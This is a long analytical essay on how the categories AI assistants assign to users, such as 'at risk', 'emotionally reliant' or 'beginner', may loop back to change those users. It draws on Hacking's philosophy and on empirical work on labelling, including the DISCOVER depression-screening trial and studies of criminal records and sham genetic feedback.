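The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi argued in 2010 that dogs went through the whole loop, a case Laimann (2018) summarises in *Capricious Kinds*. People bred from the animals they classified as tame, and the offspring became tamer. Once these animals no longer fitted the category "wolf", people reclassified them, first as "domestic dog" and later as particular breeds. The dogs did not need to know how they were classified, and Khalidi asks why a loop that runs through breeding should matter less than one that runs through awareness.

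By 2007 Hacking had stopped defending the boundary. He replied to Cooper that natural kinds and human kinds are not clear enough classes to be either distinct or the same. He also gave up interactive kinds as a separate class, but still insisted that classifications and people interact. Hacking (2006), in *Kinds of People*, an earlier draft of the lecture, says he "utterly" rejects the idea of such a class. Some philosophers still use the term. Bird, in *Human Kinds, Interactive Kinds, and Realism about Kinds*, applies it to any kind of people that owes its existence and character to the way we classify.

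Cooper and Khalidi seem right that feedback alone doesn't separate people from everything else, but awareness still makes a practical difference. A user who knows which words bring up a crisis message can avoid them, whereas a wolf can't pretend to be fierce so that the breeder will leave it alone. Without Hacking's boundary, we can ask whether the category "at-risk user" changes the people in it, how it does so, and whether anything then changes the category. We don't need to decide whether it belongs to a special class of categories.

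### Kinds that are partly biological

Some conditions may be both indifferent and interactive. In 1999 Hacking discussed schizophrenia, childhood autism and what he called mental retardation, which many researchers think have a biological basis. The label affects the patients, even though it might not affect the underlying disorder. In his 2006 *London Review of Books* essay *Making Up People*, which has the same title as his 1986 essay, Hacking allowed that rare genetic anomalies might cause most cases of autism. Those anomalies would be a fixed target for research, but they would not determine how autistic people live, which had changed a great deal in sixty years.

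Tsou (2025) puts more weight on biology. He argues that biological kinds support stable inferences from known cases to new ones, and that looping effects are a poor way to distinguish the human sciences from the natural sciences. How far he and Hacking disagree about a particular diagnosis depends on what one wants to predict. For example, a drug's effect on the brain may stay the same while patients' complaints and ways of life change.

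Hacking's history of schizophrenia, which Laimann retells, shows how quickly patients' complaints can change. Doctors at first emphasised "flat affect", a lack of emotional expression, and thought hearing voices was a minor symptom that wasn't specific to schizophrenia. Because voices caused little concern, patients reported them freely. About thirty years later, researchers developing working criteria for the diagnosis found that practically all patients heard voices, and made this a major criterion. Then schizophrenia became a diagnosis people tried to avoid, so they stopped reporting voices, and doctors gave the symptom less weight again.

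This is a serious problem for an assistant that looks for psychosis in a chat, because it works mainly from what people write. Even if psychosis has a stable biological basis, people may be more or less willing to mention hearing voices depending on what they expect to happen if they do. The assistant therefore has to rely on self-reports, which are the part of the condition most likely to loop.

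Hacking also warned against confusing classificatory looping with *biolooping*, in which a change of mind changes the body. He cited research on patients whose depression improved with behavioural therapy and no drugs, and whose serotonin levels moved close to those of people without depression. This can happen without any change in classification. A frightening message from an assistant might likewise raise someone's heart rate without changing how they see themselves or what anyone means by "at risk". The two processes can also strengthen each other.

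### What makes such categories hard to study

Laimann divides Hacking's loop into two phases. In the first, people change in response to a classification, which sociologists already studied under the name of labelling theory. In the second, the people in charge of the classification notice that it no longer fits, and revise it. Laimann thinks Hacking's critics and defenders were arguing about the wrong thing when they focused on whether this loop makes human kinds too unstable to count as natural kinds.

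Many things change without causing problems for scientists, who know, for example, how the boiling point of water varies with atmospheric pressure. Some feedback also keeps people the same. If an assistant takes a user for a beginner and gives them only simple explanations, they may remain a beginner for longer. The category would then look reliable, and nobody would see a reason to revise it.

Laimann argues that human interactive kinds cause trouble because their members are *capricious*, meaning that they behave in unexpected ways that undermine the existing theory. This is because these kinds are often *hybrid kinds*, which combine a base kind with the social status that comes with it. The combination makes it hard to work out what keeps the members the same or makes them change.

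ChatGPT's under-18 category fits this description well. The base is a date of birth, and the status is the teen account and its settings. If people in teen accounts ask more homework questions than adults do, some of the difference may come from being under 18 and some from using an account that steers homework towards tutoring. An adult wrongly placed in a teen account has the status without the base. The classification can't change that adult's age, but it can change the usage patterns a provider attributes to teenagers.

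Hybrid kinds can be studied, though it is hard. In *Representation versus emancipation*, Marchionni and Godman accept that human kinds change as people interact with their categories, but argue that researchers can still learn about these kinds and the mechanisms that sustain them. A provider can record which treatment each account received and when, an unusual advantage that the Ontario doctor did not have with his colleagues' patients.

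### A score that nobody sees

Suppose a model's activations contain an estimate that the doctoral student is emotionally fragile. The estimate has no name and no screen displays it. If it doesn't influence the model's replies either, it is an indifferent kind for her, like "quark".

If a private score makes the assistant gentler with the student, there is feedback, but it is unclear from Hacking's texts whether this is enough to make the category an interactive kind. In 1995 he considered young children and severely autistic people, who may not know how others classify them. Laimann reports that he allowed the feedback to pass through "a larger human unit", such as the family, whose members do know. That can't work for a private score, because the student's family and supervisor don't know about it either.

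The hyperactive classroom suggests that a classification can also change people through how they are treated. But if treatment were enough without any awareness of the classification, Hacking's reply to Mary Douglas would fail, because microbes also change in response to how people treat them.

The people Hacking described in 1999 differ from microbes in that they come to *experience themselves* as a certain kind of person because of how others treat them. On this reading, a private score can have two different effects. The student may get less criticism and hand in a weaker chapter without thinking differently about herself. This is behavioural confirmation, and it may harm her, but she is changing in the way microbes do. Or she may notice how careful the assistant has become and conclude that she is someone who can't take criticism. The score has then reached her as an implied label, and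 the first phase of Hacking's loop has begun.

The second effect may be more likely with a chatbot than with other software. In *Making Up a Mimic*, Fellows (2023) applies Hacking's ideas to AI tools and argues that they belong to indifferent kinds but are designed to make us believe they are interactive. A sudden change of tone is easier to take personally when it comes from something that talks like a person.

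For a private score, the second phase is harder to complete. Nobody has written down what "fragile" means in the activations, so no expert can notice that the definition no longer fits. Retraining on chats from users who now write differently might still change the category without anyone revising it. Hacking's five elements fit this case poorly, because his experts are people who hold beliefs and change them. In 1999 he mentioned that we might one day become aware of how machines classify us, but he left the question for later because self-conscious knowledge then played so little part in such classification.

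### Categories with a public name

A public category is more likely to complete the loop. The table compares multiple personality with OpenAI's category of users who show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

| Element | Multiple personality | Emotionally reliant users |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A psychiatric diagnosis | Attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being |
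| People | Patients who came to live as "multiples" | About 0.15 percent of weekly users, by OpenAI's 2025 estimate |
| Institutions | Clinics, a professional society, training courses, talk shows | OpenAI, with its detection systems and rules for replies |
| Knowledge | "Early abuse causes it"; "5 percent have it" | Published percentages, and the belief that a chat can reveal the attachment |
| Experts | Therapists and psychiatrists who accepted the diagnosis | OpenAI's researchers and the clinicians who advise them |

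Four of the five elements are clearly in place, but the fifth, the people, is weaker. Patients with multiple personality knew their diagnosis, and many built a life around it, whereas many of the 0.15 percent may not know that anyone would call them reliant. For the loop to start, they would have to read about the category and recognise themselves, or work it out from ChatGPT's replies.

People can also interact with a classification by resisting it rather than accepting it. Hacking lists ten "engines" that help to make up people, the last of which is resistance, in which people try to take back control of their own classification. His main example is homosexuality, which doctors treated as a medical matter from the late nineteenth century until gay pride and its predecessors won back control of the category. People who are happy with an AI companion might similarly insist that nothing is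 wrong with them. If OpenAI responded by distinguishing contented attachment from harmful attachment, their resistance would have changed the classification.

A cut-off on a continuous scale can also create a category of people. In 1998 the World Health Organization defined "overweight" as a body mass index above 25 and "obese" as one above 30. Hacking remarks that being overweight, unlike being obese, has no important effect on life expectancy. The cut-offs nevertheless produced two kinds of people. An attachment score would work the same way. Who counts as reliant would depend on the threshold, and people just above it may have little in common with those at the top of the scale.

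"AI psychosis" is the popular name for delusions that develop or worsen during heavy use of a chatbot. It isn't a formal diagnosis, though it has spread much further than OpenAI's phrase about heightened attachment. Someone who holds a delusion may well reject the label because the belief seems true to them. Relatives may learn the term first, start to watch for signs and treat the person differently. Hacking described this route through the family in 1995. The content of the delusions could also change as stories about them circulate, much as animal personalities spread among patients after the talk shows. This is a prediction from Hacking's account and still needs evidence from cases.

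Chatbots can also help to spread the category. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, distinguish looping effects from another kind of feedback, in which people adopt phrases written by AI systems and the phrases enter common language. With "AI psychosis", the two could easily combine. A worried user might ask an assistant what the term means, and the assistant would describe the typical case to someone who may soon fit the description, as talk shows did with multiple personality in the 1980s.

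"At risk of suicide" differs from the other categories because its feedback loop is much older than chatbots. Hacking argues that the modern understanding of suicide, which links it closely to depression and treats an attempt as a cry for help, grew out of statistics and medicine from about 1825. He thinks that what experts know about suicidal people in the West is true, partly because those people have grown up with these meanings and stereotypes. An assistant that offers a hotline number is a new institution in this old loop. Its own effect is harder to isolate because a user who receives the message already knows what it implies.

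"Beginner" has little science behind it, but even slang labels can change how people behave, which in turn changes what the labels describe. Hacking's example is "hip" and "square". People who were afraid of being square tried to be hip, and the hip moved on to something else. Similarly, if users learned that certain questions made an assistant treat them as beginners, some would stop asking them, and those questions would become a less reliable sign of a beginner.

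### One user, or the whole category

If the doctoral student comes to see herself as fragile, she has changed, but the meaning of "fragile user" and people's beliefs about fragile users have not. For the category to change in Hacking's sense, enough of its members would have to change that the old description no longer fit, and somebody would have to revise it. A study that follows individual users for a month could find changes in those users but would probably miss a change in the category.

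Laimann recommends that philosophers stop calling kinds "unstable", because the word can mean either that a kind's members have changed or that people's beliefs about them have. Counts are ambiguous in a similar way. Hacking contrasts obesity, which had become more common however one defined it, with autism, where experts disagreed about whether there were more autistic children or only wider definitions and more alert doctors. In 2006, American news reports announced that autism was common among children. Hacking points out that the survey behind them had asked parents whether a doctor or other health professional had ever told them that their child had autism, so it counted reported diagnoses.

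OpenAI's figures need the same care. If the share of users with signs of emotional attachment doubled, people might have become more attached, or the detection system might have become more sensitive. Users might also have picked up the vocabulary of attachment from the news and begun using it to describe habits they already had. Only this last explanation would involve a looping effect in Hacking's sense, and the loop would be incomplete until OpenAI changed what it counts in response.

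## Does being labelled ill, deviant or at risk make people worse?

For a category to loop, the people in it first have to change. Sociologists had long disputed whether labels change people for the worse when Hacking took up classification in 1983. In *Social Pathology* (1951), the American sociologist Edwin Lemert observed that people break rules for many reasons, usually with little consequence. He called this *primary deviance*. *Secondary deviance* begins when someone reorganises their behaviour around others' reactions. Lemert's example is a schoolboy who is punished for a prank he played out of excess energy, then causes another disturbance through clumsiness, then takes the blame for something he didn't do. The teacher starts calling him a bad boy. He resents it, but he may also find that the role has rewards, and he begins to play it.

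Howard Becker's *Outsiders* (1963) argued that no act is deviant in itself, and that groups create outsiders by making rules and applying them to particular people. Becker's scheme included the falsely accused, who have kept the rules but whom others treat as rule-breakers. A student who is only tired but gets an AI assistant's suicide protocol is in the same position.

Thomas Scheff brought the idea to psychiatry in *Being Mentally Ill* (1966). Many people go through spells of behaviour that others find strange and have no other name for, and most of these spells pass. But Scheff argued that if others call the behaviour mental illness, they start to reward the person for acting like a patient and to block any return to ordinary life. He thought labelling was the main reason such spells became lasting. *Label matters*, a 2025 paper on how laypeople see depression, separates two effects in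 Scheff's theory. Other people react to the patient according to the prevailing idea of mental illness, and the patient adopts the role and builds a fairly stable identity around it.

Walter Gove argued in 1970 that the symptoms produce the label, not the reverse. Most people who reach a psychiatric hospital are seriously disturbed before anyone calls them mentally ill, and their families have often spent a long time explaining it away. Treatment then helps many of them. Gove's objection applies well beyond psychiatry. If the users whom an assistant flags as at risk are doing badly a year later, the most likely explanation is that they were already at risk when it flagged them.

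### Link's compromise

Bruce Link's *modified labelling theory*, which he published with colleagues in papers of 1987 and 1989, gives up the claim that labels cause mental illness in the first place. It says that a label can still do damage, by the following route:

1. Everyone grows up with beliefs about how most people treat mental patients.
2. When a person enters treatment, these beliefs suddenly apply to them.
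3. Expecting rejection, they keep the treatment secret, avoid people who might reject them, or try to educate those people.
4. These defences can cost them friends, work and self-esteem.
5. With less support, they are more vulnerable to further illness.

In 1987, Link measured how strongly people believed that others look down on mental patients, both among patients and former patients and among people who had never had treatment. A stronger belief was associated with demoralisation, lost income and unemployment only among the patients and former patients. If general pessimism explained the correlation, it should have appeared in both groups. The causation could still run the other way, because patients who had already lost a job because of their illness had good reason to expect rejection.

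In Link's theory, labelled people can withdraw because they expect rejection, even if nobody has rejected them. *Caregivers' views on stigmatization and discrimination of people affected by leprosy* applies the theory to people in Ghana who anticipate how society will react to them, keep to themselves and mostly stay in the leprosarium. According to *A qualitative exploration of the experience of individual-level stigma among adolescents*, the theory is based on work with adults and may need changes for teenagers. Scheff's version has also needed a correction. *Becoming the Denigrated Other*, on reactions to a bipolar diagnosis, cites Lally's finding that patients take on their new role actively and try at every stage to keep a good opinion of themselves.

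Scheff and Link make different predictions about a private flag. If an assistant tells the doctoral student that she seems to be at risk, and nobody else finds out, Scheff's theory predicts little harm because there is no audience to push her into the role, though the assistant itself might do some of the pushing. Under Link's theory, she can be worse off anyway, because she already has beliefs about how people treat someone who is suicidal. She may cancel lunch with a friend to avoid talking about it. A kinder tone from the assistant would do little to prevent that.

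### When the label is a criminal record

Gove's objection is hard to answer in psychiatry because people are rarely diagnosed at random. Florida's courts offer a better test. A judge there who sentences someone to probation for a felony can withhold the formal "adjudication of guilt". Two people can therefore commit similar crimes and serve similar probation, but only one becomes a convicted felon. The other keeps all their civil rights and can lawfully say on a job application that they have no felony conviction.

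Chiricos, Barrick and colleagues (2007), in *Labeling of Convicted Felons and Its Consequences for Recidivism*, studied 95,919 people whom Florida courts sentenced to probation between 2000 and 2002. Those formally labelled as felons were significantly more likely to be convicted of another felony within two years than those for whom judges withheld the label. The difference was larger for women, for white people, and for those with no conviction before the age of 30. Florida State University's *When criminal label closes doors, felons more likely to re-offend* reports that judges withheld the label in about 60 percent of cases and that 19 percent of the whole sample reoffended. It also reports that the label raised the odds of reoffending by 19 percent for women relative to men, and by 16 percent for white people relative to minorities.

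Chiricos explains this pattern by arguing that a felony record harms people more when they have a greater stake in conforming. A 45-year-old bookkeeper with no earlier convictions loses a career, while someone with four has little left to lose. If the same were true of other labels, they would do the most harm to the people they describe least accurately.

The study's weakness is that judges decided who got the label. A judge may withhold it from a defendant who seems remorseful or whose family has come to court, and such defendants might have stayed out of trouble anyway. Researchers can adjust for age and criminal record but not for the judge's impression of the defendant. The study also measures reoffending by conviction, which depends on police, prosecutors and judges as well as on the offender. Some labelled people may have behaved no worse than the others but been treated less leniently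 the second time.

*Diversion in the Criminal Justice System* (Mueller-Smith and Schnepel, 2021) addresses the first problem. Diversion gives a defendant a chance to avoid a criminal record. In Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston, first-time felony defendants' chances of getting it changed abruptly twice. People whose cases fell just before and just after each change should be alike in every other way, remorse included, so a sharp difference in their later lives is probably an effect of diversion. Diversion halved reoffending and raised quarterly employment rates by nearly 50 percent over ten years. According to a 2020 draft of the paper, the change persisted even after 20 years.

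This is among the best evidence on labelling, and it answers Gove's objection for this kind of label. But lenience doesn't always work. *Second chance*, the two economists' summary of their study, cites research on drunk driving by Hansen (2015), in which people who were punished less severely may have been more likely to reoffend.

Neither the Florida nor the Texas study shows that anyone came to think of themselves as a criminal. A felony conviction closes off jobs and civil rights, and that alone could explain the results. The closest parallel for AI assistants and their providers is therefore restricting or disabling an account, which takes something away from the user whatever they think about it. This is much less serious, since losing access to a chatbot is a nuisance for most people, while a criminal record can affect someone for decades.

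### An automated message about depression

The nearest thing to a trial of an automated distress flag comes from Germany. The DISCOVER trial recruited adults online for a study of "stress and psychological well-being" and gave them the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire that asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 27, and 10 or more counts as a positive screen. Kohlmann, Sikorski and colleagues (2024), in *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening (DISCOVER)*, took 1,178 people who scored at least 10 but had no diagnosis, and randomly gave them one of three things:

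- *No feedback:* a thank-you and information about the follow-up surveys.
- *Generic feedback:* a statement that they had significant depressive symptoms, advice to see a professional, a link for making an appointment, and facts about depression and its treatment.
- *Tailored feedback:* the same, but fitted to the person. It named the symptoms they had reported, for example, and took account of whether they themselves thought they were depressed.

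Six months later, depression scores had fallen by 3.4 points without feedback, 3.5 with generic feedback and 3.7 with tailored feedback. These differences could easily be due to chance. People who got feedback were no more likely to seek help or start treatment, although German health insurance covers psychotherapy.

So the message didn't help. A second analysis, *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025), examines whether it did harm, using the 948 participants who had followed the procedure and answered at least one later survey. The table gives the share of each group who got worse by more than a set amount.

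| Outcome | Generic | Tailored | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse depression, 1 month | 5.7% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Worse depression, 6 months | 4.1% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| More troubled by symptoms, 1 month | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| More troubled by symptoms, 6 months | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| More frequent suicidal thoughts, 1 month | 12.3% | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| More frequent suicidal thoughts, 6 months | 10.5% | 13.1% | 9.4% |

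Only one of these figures differs significantly from the no-feedback group. After a month, 37 of the 300 people who received generic feedback reported more frequent suicidal thoughts than at the start, compared with 20 of the 312 who received no feedback. If the message caused that difference, it made suicidal thoughts more frequent for about one in 17 people who read it.

There are several reasons to doubt that it did. Sikorski and colleagues made 16 comparisons with the no-feedback group, counting two further outcomes about wrong diagnoses and unnecessary treatment. If feedback had no effect on anything and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result passing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56 percent. A simple correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/16, roughly 0.003, and the p-value of 0.01 here does not meet it. The researchers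 chose not to correct because they considered missing a real harm worse than raising a false alarm. That is reasonable for a safety analysis, but it means that one positive result among 16 is weak evidence.

Other details also weaken the case. At six months, the tailored-feedback group had the highest rate, and no group differed significantly from the one without feedback. It is hard to see why a generic message would increase suicidal thoughts when a more personal version of the same message doesn't, and the two groups used the feedback in much the same way. When the trial began, 19 percent of the no-feedback group, by chance, already had suicidal thoughts on more than half the days, compared with 13 percent of the generic group. Slightly more of the no-feedback group were therefore near the top of the scale and had little room to get worse.

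But an effect that fades by six months could be dangerous while it lasts. Sikorski and colleagues cite an observational study of internet searches in which people who used screening tools that referred them to in-person care were more likely to search later for terms suggesting suicidal intent. A randomised trial of screening and feedback in doctors' surgeries found no such effect. Researchers should treat the one-month result as a warning and test it in a trial designed for that purpose.

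### What the trial says about false positives

DISCOVER is unusually informative about people whom a screening tool labels wrongly, because interviewers telephoned participants a few days after the screening and went through the diagnostic criteria with them. Of the 820 they reached, 306 (37 percent) did not have major depression. Sikorski and colleagues found no sign that these people did worse with feedback than without it, although they should have if false labels tend to make themselves true. Nor did feedback lead doctors to diagnose or treat more of them by mistake. But each group had only 11 to 13 wrong diagnoses, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

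An average effect of zero could also mean that feedback helps some people and harms others. In *Heterogeneity in Effects of Automated Results Feedback After Online Depression Screening*, Klee, Jaeger and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups using a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits participants by their characteristics. They found no group that feedback reliably helped or harmed. In an exploratory analysis, people who believed more strongly that treatment could help them did slightly worse with generic feedback, which is the opposite of what one might expect and may well be noise.

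The label wasn't news to most participants, since 87 percent already thought they were or might be depressed before they saw any result. The no-feedback group had also just answered nine questions about low mood, sleep and thoughts of death, and could draw their own conclusions from them. *Benefits and harms of internet-based depression screening followed by automated feedback* (Sikorski, 2025), a dissertation on the project, describes interviews with 26 participants from all three groups. The questions alone made some of them recognise that they were depressed, and some found this a burden. The trial therefore effectively compared a stated label with an implied one, and the two may have had similar effects.

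In all three groups, everyone who reported suicidal thoughts on more than half the days saw a crisis message that urged them to get help and listed emergency services. DISCOVER therefore did not test whether showing a hotline number is better than not showing one.

The German study also tested only a single message, and nobody treated participants differently afterwards. An assistant that concludes a user is depressed can keep acting on that conclusion every day, and it may have reached it from a few remarks in a chat, without a questionnaire. The German results make it less likely that being told once does lasting harm, but they don't show what months of altered treatment would do.

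### False news about one's own genes

Researchers can't ethically tell healthy people they are suicidal, but some have told healthy participants they carry risky genes and explained the deception afterwards. For *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses* (2026), Vogel, Barthel and colleagues took cheek swabs from 76 healthy young adults, mostly psychology students, and pretended to analyse the samples. Some days later, each participant got an official-looking report. A third read that their genes made them very susceptible to stress, a third that their susceptibility was low, and a third that it was low but that they had a high risk of diabetes. The researchers included the diabetes group to check whether any bad news would have the same effect.

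Participants then did a mock job interview in front of two unsmiling people in lab coats, and afterwards counted backwards from 2,043 in steps of 17. Those with the "stress genes" were more concerned about their result than the other two groups. They were more restless than the low-risk group just after reading the report, and more restless than the diabetes group just after the interview. But their blood pressure, heart rate and cortisol, a stress hormone, responded no more strongly than anyone else's. They did no worse on a memory test and reported no more stress over the previous three months.

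The label changed how people said they felt, but Vogel and colleagues found no other effects. With about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed small bodily effects. The label may also have been fairly weak, since the stress-gene group rated their belief in their own susceptibility at an average of only 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Vogel and colleagues point out that people have had years to learn how they handle stress, so one report may not change their view much.

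An earlier experiment did find bodily effects. Turnwald and colleagues (2019) told people that they had a genetic risk related to obesity. According to Vogel and colleagues, the participants' bodies responded in line with what they had been told, for example in their breathing and circulation during exercise, and the belief sometimes had a larger effect than the gene. The two experiments may not conflict. People can't decide to release less cortisol, but how hard they breathe on a treadmill depends partly on how hard they try, and someone who expects to tire early may hold back.

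Depression lies between the two, since it is partly biological but also depends on effort and expectation. *Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder* (Kaya, Savitskaya and Bloom, 2025) reviews several experiments with sham tests for a "depression gene". In one, people told they had the gene thought depression was more likely and felt less able to cope with future bad moods than those told they didn't.

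Another of these experiments, by Lebowitz and Ahn, is more troubling for anyone who wants to measure feedback effects. After the sham result, participants filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms over the past two weeks. Those told they had the gene reported more symptoms than those told they didn't, and more than a group given bad news about high blood pressure. The researchers had assigned the results at random, so a worse two weeks can't explain the difference. The label had changed what participants remembered or how they judged it.

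In a chat, this bias would be enough to sustain a feedback loop. Suppose the assistant tells the student that she shows signs of depression and then asks how she has been sleeping. She now remembers the two bad nights more readily than the five good ones. Her answer seems to confirm the inference, although neither her sleep nor her mood has changed. Vogel and colleagues looked for the same bias in reports of long-term stress and didn't find it, so the bias may depend on the label or the questionnaire. Kaya and colleagues suggest that clinicians record a patient's symptoms before disclosing a genetic result. An assistant could likewise ask about symptoms before offering an interpretation.

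The genetic science behind these labels is poor. Kaya and colleagues note that studies linking depression to single genes have been hard to replicate and that some of the large effects may have been false positives. Some customers of real gene tests may therefore be in much the same position as the people in the experiments.

### What a diagnosis does to observers

In Scheff's theory, labels affect people largely through how others respond to them, and psychologists can study those responses without deceiving anyone about their own health. In *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health*, Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to read short descriptions of people with mild problems. They chose cases meant to divide readers evenly on whether the person had a disorder. For half the readers, the description began with a specific diagnosis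 of the person.

The first study, with 261 readers, used the labels depression, bipolar disorder and generalised anxiety disorder. The second, with 684, used post-traumatic stress disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and binge eating. In both, the label made readers more likely to think that the person needed professional treatment. In the first study, labelled people also got more sympathy (3.43 against 3.15 on a five-point scale), and readers thought their problems were more likely to last (3.11 against 2.74). Neither of these effects was significant in the second study, where readers instead thought that labelled people had less control over their problems and deserved slightly more allowances at work, in their studies and at home.

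These differences are small, and in the first study bipolar disorder accounted for most of them. Altmann and colleagues suggest that a label has the most effect when people wouldn't otherwise have seen the behaviour as a disorder. But these are the kind of borderline cases in which an automated system has to guess. A reader who knows only that the student wrote "I'm done" at 2 a.m. will be influenced more by the words "at risk" than someone who has read a long and desperate message.

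The experiments measured only observers, so they don't show how the labelled person fares. But treating someone with sympathy and low expectations can be bad for them. A supervisor who believes that a student can't help her difficulties may extend every deadline and stop asking for the chapter. The studies also don't establish whether an assistant behaves like Altmann's readers when its context contains a diagnosis.

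Altmann and colleagues cite a study by Ahuvia and colleagues (2024), in which college students who described themselves as depressed felt less in control of their symptoms than other students with equally severe symptoms. The label may have made them feel less in control, or students who already felt helpless may have been more likely to describe themselves as depressed.

### Asking about suicide

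One common fear about labels, that mentioning suicide to someone will put the idea in their head, is mostly unfounded. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, a 2019 review, reports a survey in which 65 percent of ethics committee members were concerned that research on suicide might increase participants' risk. But the review finds that discussing suicide with patients often reduces distress and suicidal thoughts. It describes one study of patients with bipolar disorder in which 17 out of 20 did not find the subject distressing.

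An earlier review by Dazzi and colleagues (2014) covered 13 papers, none of which found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked about them. In the best-known experiment, Gould and colleagues (2005) gave more than 2,000 American high-school students a survey either with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, the students who had answered those questions were no more distressed or suicidal than the rest. Among students who were depressed or had attempted suicide before, those who had been asked about suicide seemed somewhat less distressed than those who had not.

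The one-month result in DISCOVER is compatible with this. Everyone in DISCOVER, including the no-feedback group, answered a question about suicidal thoughts, so any harm must have come from what the generic message told people afterwards, not from the question, to which they could say no.

Researchers and clinicians usually ask about suicide once, in a setting where the question is expected and someone is available to help if the answer is yes. These studies therefore don't justify an assistant asking repeatedly. A student who is asked for the third time in a week, each time after complaining about footnotes, will probably take the question as a judgment about her.

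### What makes a label harmful or helpful

The evidence of harm is clearest for labels that take something away from people. In a study whose design rules out most other explanations, a criminal record made people's lives worse. It does this partly by shutting them out of work. DISCOVER detected no lasting effect from an on-screen message that changed nothing else in participants' lives. A label's content seems to matter less than how others then treat the person, though nobody has compared the two directly.

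Labels that present a problem as fixed also seem to be worse than labels that present it as changeable. Kaya and colleagues describe experiments in which people with symptoms of depression watched a short video explaining that the effects of genes depend on the environment and can change. The viewers became more hopeful about recovery and more confident of managing a future episode, and in one experiment these gains were still present six weeks later. A video of this kind also undid much of the pessimism caused by a sham gene test, though it did not correct the distorted memory of symptoms. By extrapolation, "you sound worn out tonight" should be safer than "you are a vulnerable person", but no one has tested the two sentences on users of an assistant.

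A label can also be a relief. In interviews that Kaya and colleagues review, patients who had learned a biological explanation for their depression blamed themselves less and felt less ashamed. The same explanation made other patients expect less from treatment. The effect may depend on what the person believed before. Hearing that she is ill helps someone who thought she was lazy, but may harm someone who thought she was having a bad month.

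Labels may also encourage people to look for help. Reavley, Jorm and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey*, showed 6,142 Australians a description of someone who was well, mildly troubled or clearly depressed, and asked what, if anything, was wrong. Nearly half used the word "depression" for a person whose symptoms fell short of the diagnosis. The survey did not find that such loose use of the term makes people more distressed or less willing to help themselves, two effects that critics fear. Respondents who used the label were more likely to say they would see a health professional or take medication in the same situation, and no less likely to say they would exercise or keep busy.

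But people who say so in a survey may not act on it. In DISCOVER, people with real symptoms who got the label, the advice and a link for making an appointment sought help no more often than people who got none of these. Sikorski's dissertation recommends that online screening services also offer some human guidance.

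## Do people grow to fit the type a machine assigns them?

The types that assistants assign can be neutral or flattering, such as "beginner" or "careful planner," unlike a diagnosis or a conviction. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people start to act like the type they are told they are.

In an early experiment, *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity*, Kraut (1973) had women collect money for the Heart Association door to door in New Haven, Connecticut. When people gave, the collector told a random half of them that they were generous and that she wished more people were as charitable. When people refused, she gave a random half a health leaflet and said that even uncharitable people like them were getting one. One to two weeks later, a man who didn't know what anyone had heard came to collect for multiple sclerosis.

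When asked again, donors who had been called charitable gave 70 cents on average, while other donors gave 41 cents. Among people who had refused the first time, those called uncharitable gave 23 cents and the rest gave 33, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kraut suggests that they may have rejected the insulting label, or that they gave so little anyway that a label could hardly reduce it.

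The man failed to reach 38 percent of the donors labelled charitable, compared with 17 or 18 percent of each of the other groups. If the people he missed were less generous than those he reached, the results overstate the label's effect. In the worst case, if none of the roughly 23 missing donors would have given anything, the labelled group's average drops to about 43 cents and the effect almost disappears.

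Kraut doubted that the label simply gave people a new self-image. Among those who heard no label, the size of their first donation was almost unrelated to the size of their second, so people may not normally draw conclusions about their character from a small donation. A stranger's remark may make them notice what they have just done and draw the conclusion themselves.

When people judge what kind of person they are, they also seem to consider why they acted. In *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, Burger and Caldwell (2003) paid some people a dollar to sign a petition about homelessness. These people were less likely than unpaid signers to see themselves as altruistic, and two days later they agreed less often to help with a food drive.

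A label can change how people explain something they did earlier. Cornelissen, Dewitte and colleagues (2007), in *Whatever people say I am, that's what I am*, studied people who had done something good for the environment for unrelated reasons. After hearing a "green" label, they reinterpreted what they had done to fit it. Similarly, if the doctoral student works at night only because her flatmates are noisy by day, she could come to believe she does it because she is a night owl.

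### Telling children they are tidy

Kraut's collectors applied a label once, but Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975) tested labels repeated over eight days in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*. One class of ten-year-olds kept hearing that they were neat and tidy, a second kept hearing that they should be, and a third heard nothing about tidiness.

According to Cass (2014), who summarises the experiment on a psychology blog, the researchers measured littering before the eight days began by giving each class a written assignment and telling the children to put it in the bin afterwards. Only 15 to 20 percent did. The "tidy" class then improved the most and kept its improvement at a follow-up two weeks later. By then, the class told that it ought to be tidy had fallen slightly below the class told nothing.

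Only 15 percent of the "tidy" class had used the bin at the start, so the label was false of most of the children when their teacher applied it. This makes it a good example of a benign self-fulfilling label. Miller and colleagues suggest that urging people to be tidy implies that they aren't, whereas telling them that they already are disguises the attempt to persuade them. Similarly, an assistant that tells the student to take more breaks implies that she is bad at looking after herself. If it instead tells her that she is someone who knows when to stop, she may live up to the description, partly because she doesn't notice that the assistant is steering her.

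Each method was tried on only one class, though, so a few influential children or an unusually persuasive teacher could have produced the whole difference. The teacher also praised the "tidy" class for not dropping sweet wrappers, and praise may work without any label. In a second experiment, seven-year-olds who repeatedly heard that they were good at maths, or motivated to do well in it, improved more than children who heard that they should be. But children who simply received reinforcement for solving problems also did well. The last tests came several weeks after the first, according to Macmillan's *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*, a textbook figure based on the study.

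### Adverts that describe the viewer

A machine can label someone without putting the label into words. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) studied online adverts that companies choose based on a person's browsing. They argue that such an advert works as an implied label once the viewer realises why it appeared.

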